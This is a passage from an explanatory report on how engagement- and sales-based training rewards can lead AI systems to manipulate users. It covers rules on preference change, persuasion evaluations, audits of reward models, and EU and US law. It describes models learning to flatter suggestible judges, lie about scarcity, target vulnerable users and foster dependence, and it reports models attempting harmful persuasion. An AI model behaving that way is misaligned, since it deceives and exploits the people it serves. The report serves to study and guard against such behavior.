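The rule protects Bob completely. Ordinary Bob gives inaction 30 points over three steps. Each exposure to conspiracy theories replaces a 10 with a −100, so even one lowers his total to −80, and he vetoes it. Bob as a conspiracy theorist would like the exposure, but he can't overrule the veto. Inaction is the only choice left, even though the conspiracy theorist gives it −300. The rule excludes any option that would leave anyone worse off than inaction would, even if no one is happy with inaction.

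An action would pass if both versions preferred it to inaction. Both would prefer a local weather report, for example, if ordinary Bob rated it at 12 and the conspiracy theorist rated it at −90. But the more the versions disagree, the fewer such actions there are. Diana and her exercise trainer have the same scores as Bob and the recommender, so the rule also forbids the nudge that many people would want her to get. Another of the paper's objectives requires preferences to develop exactly as they would under inaction, and in most of the paper's examples this too permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Inaction can also be hard to define. For a chatbot, it could mean an empty reply or a world in which the product doesn't exist.

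Kanwal and Tran propose letting people state how they want to change and using those wishes to limit how far a system may shift their preferences or beliefs. Diana could say in advance that she wants to become someone who exercises, and Bob that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Their wishes would distinguish the two cases, which the scores alone can't do. The proposal is purely theoretical, and the wishes can be influenced too. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's answers depend on how a question is worded, so a company that writes the question could steer people toward giving permission.

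### Hiding who is easy to influence

When a model can tell which users will fall for a tactic, training can favor using the tactic on those users, even if there are very few of them. This suggests keeping stored profiles, purchase histories and similar details out of the model's input, and fitting a single reward model to all users' reactions without information about who they are.

Such limits only partly help, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Williams and colleagues' chatbot identified which users to target from what they said, when nothing else distinguished them. A pooled reward model given the same conversation can also learn that encouragement earns high ratings after certain kinds of messages.

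The limits also make the model less useful. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. A model trained on the average becomes direct with everyone and serves the minority badly. On the LaMP benchmark, personalized models did 15% to 30% better than other models. A doctor's assistant that can't adapt to what a patient understands may even be dangerous.

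Gârbacea therefore proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model adapts to individuals within safety rules that are the same for everyone. For example, a shop's AI assistant could adjust its vocabulary and level of detail, but not how much pressure it applies. That boundary is hard to enforce in training because a model can use the same information about a user to adjust either. The paper also recommends learning continuously from signals such as engagement, which would allow a model to find out who is easy to influence.

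*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite of hiding traits. During training, the model sees a label for how suggestible its judge is. After training, developers always set the label to "strict", whoever the user is. This is meant to teach the model to flatter only when the label indicates a suggestible judge. The paper tests the method on a small model that checks one-digit additions and gets a larger reward for agreeing with the user when the judge is more suggestible. In a related experiment on bias, the model did best under a strict label it hadn't seen in training. However, checking sums is very different from talking with a lonely user, and a model might still respond to signs of suggestibility in the conversation instead of the label.

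Developers can check how the model treats small groups of users, whatever information it can see. If it gives harmful advice in 75% of conversations with 2% of users and never to anyone else, only 1.5% of all conversations are harmful. An auditor who reads 100 conversations at random has a 22% chance of finding no harmful ones, but would find about 75 in 100 conversations with the affected group. It is hard to know which group to sample, since the users at risk may have nothing in common except how they react. Auditors could start with users whose time in the app is rising fastest. They could also send the model the same question with different descriptions of the user, much as the loan researchers detected the hidden nationality by changing only that detail.

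## Company rules, law and outside checks

Developers may know how to make manipulation earn less reward and still not do it, because most safeguards reduce sales or engagement. Company policies, laws and outside tests can push them to act at three points. In the headphone example, a rule about the training signal would stop the shop from rewarding every purchase equally. A rule about outputs would forbid the assistant from claiming that two pairs are left when there are 200. A rule about harm would make the shop pay after the lie had cost customers money.

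A fine reduces the company's profit, but the model's reward stays the same until a developer changes it. Similarly, a rule about outputs affects what users see only if someone trains the model to follow it or adds a filter.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that one section of the spec also covers the company's own intentions. OpenAI makes a promise there about the training signal, saying that it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

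OpenAI decides which time on site counts as beneficial, though. The company's interest in return visits and daily use doesn't break the promise, since someone who comes back every day may be getting real help. But outsiders can't tell from the promise whether return visits influence training. The Model Spec leaves out the exact training method, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec. The company has published test scenarios for checking whether models comply, but these examine outputs, so a model could pass them regardless of the reward used to train it.

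Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the intended character of its model, Claude. It says that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest, and that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than time spent or a quick thumbs-up, but it is hard to measure because people often reflect long after the conversation has ended.

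*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training to create synthetic data and to rank responses. Ranking responses this way is a form of approval reward with a written standard for the judge. However, the constitution's passage on engagement describes what Claude should be like and doesn't rule out any metric for choosing between versions. In a post on user well-being, Anthropic describes evaluations of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Neither would show whether people become dependent on the model over several months.

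When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that ads would not influence answers and that it did not optimize for time spent. In technical papers, the developers of the Javo sales agent, Baidu's search ads and Meta's AI characters say they reward or select for sales, conversions or engagement. Outsiders can learn more about rewards from these papers than from policy documents. But companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can't check either source against the code that computes the reward.

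Published principles also don't guarantee much about how a model behaves for a business that uses it. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, models from OpenAI and Anthropic promoted sponsored books when told to, and a rule against lying would not have stopped most of this promotion.

### What the laws reach

The table lists the main laws and proposals relevant to behavioral rewards. Most apply to what a system shows people. Only the Digital Services Act's rules on risk clearly allow a regulator to examine what the system optimizes.

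| Rule | Status | What breaks it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies since February 2025 | Manipulation that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Outputs, but only where serious harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | A platform interface that deceives or manipulates users | Outputs |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | In force for the largest platforms and search engines | Failure to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from recommender systems | Potentially the training signal |
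| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed in September 2026 | Chatbot features likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Outputs |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Articles 10 and 17 | Proposed in November 2026 | Manipulative interfaces, or addictive features without an off switch | Outputs |
| US FTC Act and Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | In force | Deceptive or unfair practices, or subscriptions without clear terms, consent and simple cancellation | Outputs and harm |
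| New York and California laws on companion chatbots | Passed in 2025 | Missing notices that the companion is an AI, or no procedure for suicidal users | Outputs |
| New York and California laws on addictive feeds | Passed in 2024 | A personalized feed for a minor without a parent's consent | Outputs |

A regulator has to establish every element of the AI Act's ban. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their objective or effect must be to materially distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

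The lie about headphone stock satisfies most of these elements. It is deceptive and raises sales. Nobody can say which customers bought because of the lie, but the shop's own A/B test would be good evidence that it changed decisions. But buying an unnecessary pair of headphones is hardly significant harm, so the ban probably wouldn't apply, although ordinary consumer law would. The chatbot that encouraged simulated users to gamble and take drugs would violate the ban much more clearly if it treated real people the same way.

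The word "purposefully" could be an obstacle, because it fits a technique that someone chose better than one that a model learned in training. The AI Act partly deals with this by covering techniques that have the effect of distorting behavior, even if that was nobody's objective. Under its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), the provider need not intend the harm. It is still unclear how a court would apply "purposefully" to a learned technique. Deceptive techniques may be easier to prove, since a regulator can compare the assistant's claim with the stock list.

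The ban on manipulation should not cover ordinary advertising or reminders to take medication, because the recitals exclude common, lawful commercial practices and lawful medical treatment. Most reminders also fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm. The ban is more likely to miss everyday manipulation than to outlaw honest marketing. For example, a trick that costs a million customers €20 each takes €20 million in total, but may not cause significant harm to any one of them.

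The Digital Services Act covers online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Its Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, whether or not they cause significant harm. Platforms must also explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. The largest platforms must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. They must also assess risks to users' mental and physical well-being and reduce them, if necessary by changing the recommender. Regulators can demand that a company explain how its algorithm works and how the company tested it. The explanation could include the weights on clicks and replies.

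The Digital Services Act has gaps as a check on chatbots. A chatbot that answers one person privately probably isn't an online platform under the Act, because it doesn't publish users' content. Article 25 also leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already covers. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Act's scope and enforcement are too weak to prevent harm from manipulative and addictive design. They see such design as a predictable result of business models built on engagement.

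Enforcement has worked quickly at least once. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* describes how TikTok, already under scrutiny for addictive design, launched a program that paid users for screen time, then withdrew it soon after regulators opened a new investigation. The addictive features that had prompted the original investigation were still in place when the Centre wrote. The Centre says this is because companies can spend years in court disputing whether harm was "significant" or manipulation "material". A ranking formula that has the same effect is much easier to defend than paying people to scroll, which was an unusually visible case.

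### Two European proposals

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026, and the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, but neither is law yet. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts with "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to any business with an online interface, including a shop with a chatbot. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Because the test is the interface's likely effect, a company could not excuse a false claim by saying that its model had learned it. The proposal also lists designs that are unfair in all circumstances. False claims that a product is almost sold out would be illegal,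 according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

A list makes cases quicker because regulators don't have to prove the effect each time. But training can produce tricks that aren't on the list, much as the booking chatbot began talking people out of trips once a filter stopped it from claiming false success. The Commission could add new patterns without the full legislative process, but that would take months at best, while a company can retrain a model within hours. Until a new pattern is added, regulators would have to rely on the general prohibition.

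Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also explicitly count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, the kind of choice that consumer law protects. An AI companion that uses guilt to keep a user in a conversation longer could then violate the law even though the user buys nothing.

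Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered turning them off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She advises the digital rights group EDRi and fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people and protect few of them. In the public consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

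ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category, arguing that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading books or watching television. The point about addiction is fair, but a feature can bypass people's judgment without causing a disorder, as in the example of the party guest and the potato chips. An off switch is also a mild remedy, because someone who likes the streak in an exercise app can keep it.

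The remedy is much less suitable for a trained model. A streak counter is separate software that a company can disable. If an AI companion has learned from users' return visits to be clingy, that clinginess is part of how the model writes, and removing it would require different instructions or a different model. People also have no reason to turn off an influence they haven't noticed.

The KIDS Act would go further for minors. It would bar companions and general chatbots that minors can use from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. This limit on reuse would make it harder to tailor influence to a particular child, although a model could still pick up cues in the current conversation.

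Providers would have to assess risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. But Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the proposed article doesn't expressly address model training, which can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. He also asks how a provider can test for a harm that may appear only after weeks of conversations that each look harmless. A company could follow the proposal's wording and still reward a model for return visits, as long as it believed the resulting behavior was unlikely to create dependence.

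### The Amazon Prime case

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles most such cases under general consumer law. Its largest dark-pattern case concerned Amazon's Prime subscription. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the FTC charged that Amazon buried details about cost and automatic renewal and labeled the button for declining "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Customers who wanted to cancel had to go through a confusing series of steps known as "Iliad".

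Amazon settled on September 25, 2025, the second day of a trial expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which Fortune reported would cover about 35 million customers. The order requires Amazon to get express informed consent, offer a clear way to decline, and make canceling about as easy as signing up (Willkie, 2025).

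The order therefore provides refunds for the harm and sets rules for the outputs, which are Amazon's pages. Its listed terms don't stop Amazon from choosing whichever of two lawful pages gets more sign-ups. According to California Insider, Amazon says the terms largely match a process it had already used for several years. If so, the order mainly prevents Amazon from returning to the old design.

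The total payment was large by the FTC's standards but equaled less than three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which was over $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The maximum fine in the Digital Fairness Act, 6% of annual turnover, could also be too small to deter some businesses. Suppose the headphone shop lies about its stock for a year and sells 60% more as a result. At a profit margin of 20%, the extra profit equals 12% of what turnover would have been without the lie. A 6% fine on the higher turnover equals 9.6% of that same amount, so lying would be profitable even if the fine were certain. With a one-in-four chance of a fine, lying would be profitable on average at any margin above 4%. Refunds and lost customers would reduce the gain, and may deter companies more than the fine does.

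The case also shows that intent is much easier to prove when people design the trick. The FTC cited internal documents in which Amazon staff called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". There are no such messages when a model picks up a misleading phrase in training. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent to establish deception, but civil penalties for breaking a rule generally depend on what the company knew or should have known. A company can learn from test results that a reply is misleading. If it reads the replies that did best and keeps a false one, it can't plausibly blame the algorithm, although this may encourage some companies not to read them.

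The FTC has to proceed case by case partly because its general rule, the 2024 "click to cancel" rule, never took effect. Bode, a writer for the site Techdirt, reports that a federal appeals court struck it down and that New York City introduced its own rules in July 2026. The same month, PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) described a new complaint about a network of apps, involving a $1.99 charge that turned into $45 a month.

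The FTC came closer to addressing the training signal in September 2026, when it asked for comments on whether to act against ad-optimization practices that may help impersonation scams, according to a notice on Newsroom America. An ad system that learns from clicks can find the people most likely to fall for a scam without anyone at the platform intending it. A rule about optimization could make the platform responsible for that, instead of only the scammer.

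State laws on companion chatbots mostly require notices and safety procedures. New York's law requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. California's requires companies to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other methods of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A company can comply with the final law and still use return visits as a signal for training its chatbot.

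The two states' laws on addictive feeds restrict the use of behavior more directly. With some exceptions, platforms need a parent's consent before using data about a minor to choose which posts that minor sees. This keeps a child's clicks from determining what the child sees next. The restriction doesn't limit what the platform rewards when it trains the same recommender for adults.

### Tests of persuasion and influence

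Outsiders who can't see the reward used in training can still test the finished model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which the research organization FAR.AI built to measure whether a model is willing to try to persuade someone, rather than whether it succeeds. The researchers tell a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 claims, from "cake is better than pie" to incitements to serious crime. A separate model then judges whether each message attempts to persuade.

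Many leading models of the time tried to persuade even on harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious, did so in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of clearly harmful requests, but almost none after fine-tuning designed to remove its safeguards. After the researchers told Google about their results, the rate at which a later version of Gemini 2.5 tried to persuade on extreme topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

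Measuring attempts to persuade avoids exposing people to dangerous arguments, and it doesn't depend on whether a simulated user changes its mind realistically. But in APE the model is asked to persuade, whereas a model trained on behavioral rewards may manipulate people without being asked. For example, a sales assistant could refuse every request to promote violence and still lie to customers about headphones.

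*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), which presents work by the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts tests of influence into five kinds. The last column of the table shows how they apply to models trained on behavior.

| Test | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Whether the model complies when told to influence someone | Manipulation that nobody requested |
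| Automated conversations | Whether the model tries to influence a simulated user | The effect on real people, and tactics aimed at users unlike the simulated one |
| Expert attacks on the model | What specialists can provoke | Groups of users whom the specialists don't think to imitate |
| Monitoring of real conversations | What happens in actual use | What people would have done without the model |
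| Randomized trials with people | Changes in beliefs, actions and feelings | Harm to a small minority, and effects that appear after the trial |

Gausen considers randomized trials the gold standard because influence depends on the user, the context and the length of the relationship as well as the model's words. In one of the Institute's trials, 3,500 people used AI systems over a month. The researchers adjusted each model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. People came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and they became most attached to systems that sought a relationship moderately. Emotional conversations improved their mood at first but had no lasting psychological or social benefits.

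The trial didn't train a model on a behavioral reward, but it is important evidence of what such a reward could miss. If wanting rises while enjoyment falls, return visits will look like success even as the product gets worse for its users. Ratings of enjoyment over the whole month would show the decline, but a rating after the first conversation would not. The result for moderate systems also suggests that the version people find hardest to leave could pass a test designed to catch only blatant appeals for affection.

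Some developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, leaving it to its Model Spec and usage policies. A threshold for severe harm is a reasonable precaution against large influence campaigns, but a model too weak to reach it can still exploit a few lonely users if its reward favors doing so.

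### Inspecting the reward

An audit of the training process could detect problems that output tests miss. The auditor would need to know what is rewarded and how heavily, which metrics the company uses to choose between candidate versions, and how all the candidates, including the rejected ones, did in A/B tests. The metrics and test results are necessary because companies also use A/B tests to select models, and outsiders learned about the tests' role in the GPT-4o update largely from journalists' interviews with employees.

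A harmless-sounding definition of the reward, such as "predicted purchases", doesn't show whether the reward model has learned to favor false deadlines. An auditor could test this by giving the reward model pairs of replies that differ only in one false claim. If the reply with "only two left" consistently scores higher when 200 are in stock, training will favor the lie unless something else in the process prevents it. This test takes little effort and deceives no one. It would miss tactics the auditor didn't think of, so it should supplement a search through the replies that gained most from training.

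Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people game their systems. A competitor would learn a lot from years of A/B results, and spammers could use exact ranking weights to promote their posts. But companies have already disclosed some of this information in technical papers and published ranking code, without obvious damage. Stating which behaviors earn reward reveals much less than sharing the user data behind the reward model.

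More sensitive material can go to regulators in confidence, as the Digital Services Act already allows. The FTC can also demand internal information without suing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. With confidential checks, though, the public has to trust people who can't show their evidence. This is a particular problem with the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, because the platforms hire and pay the auditors.
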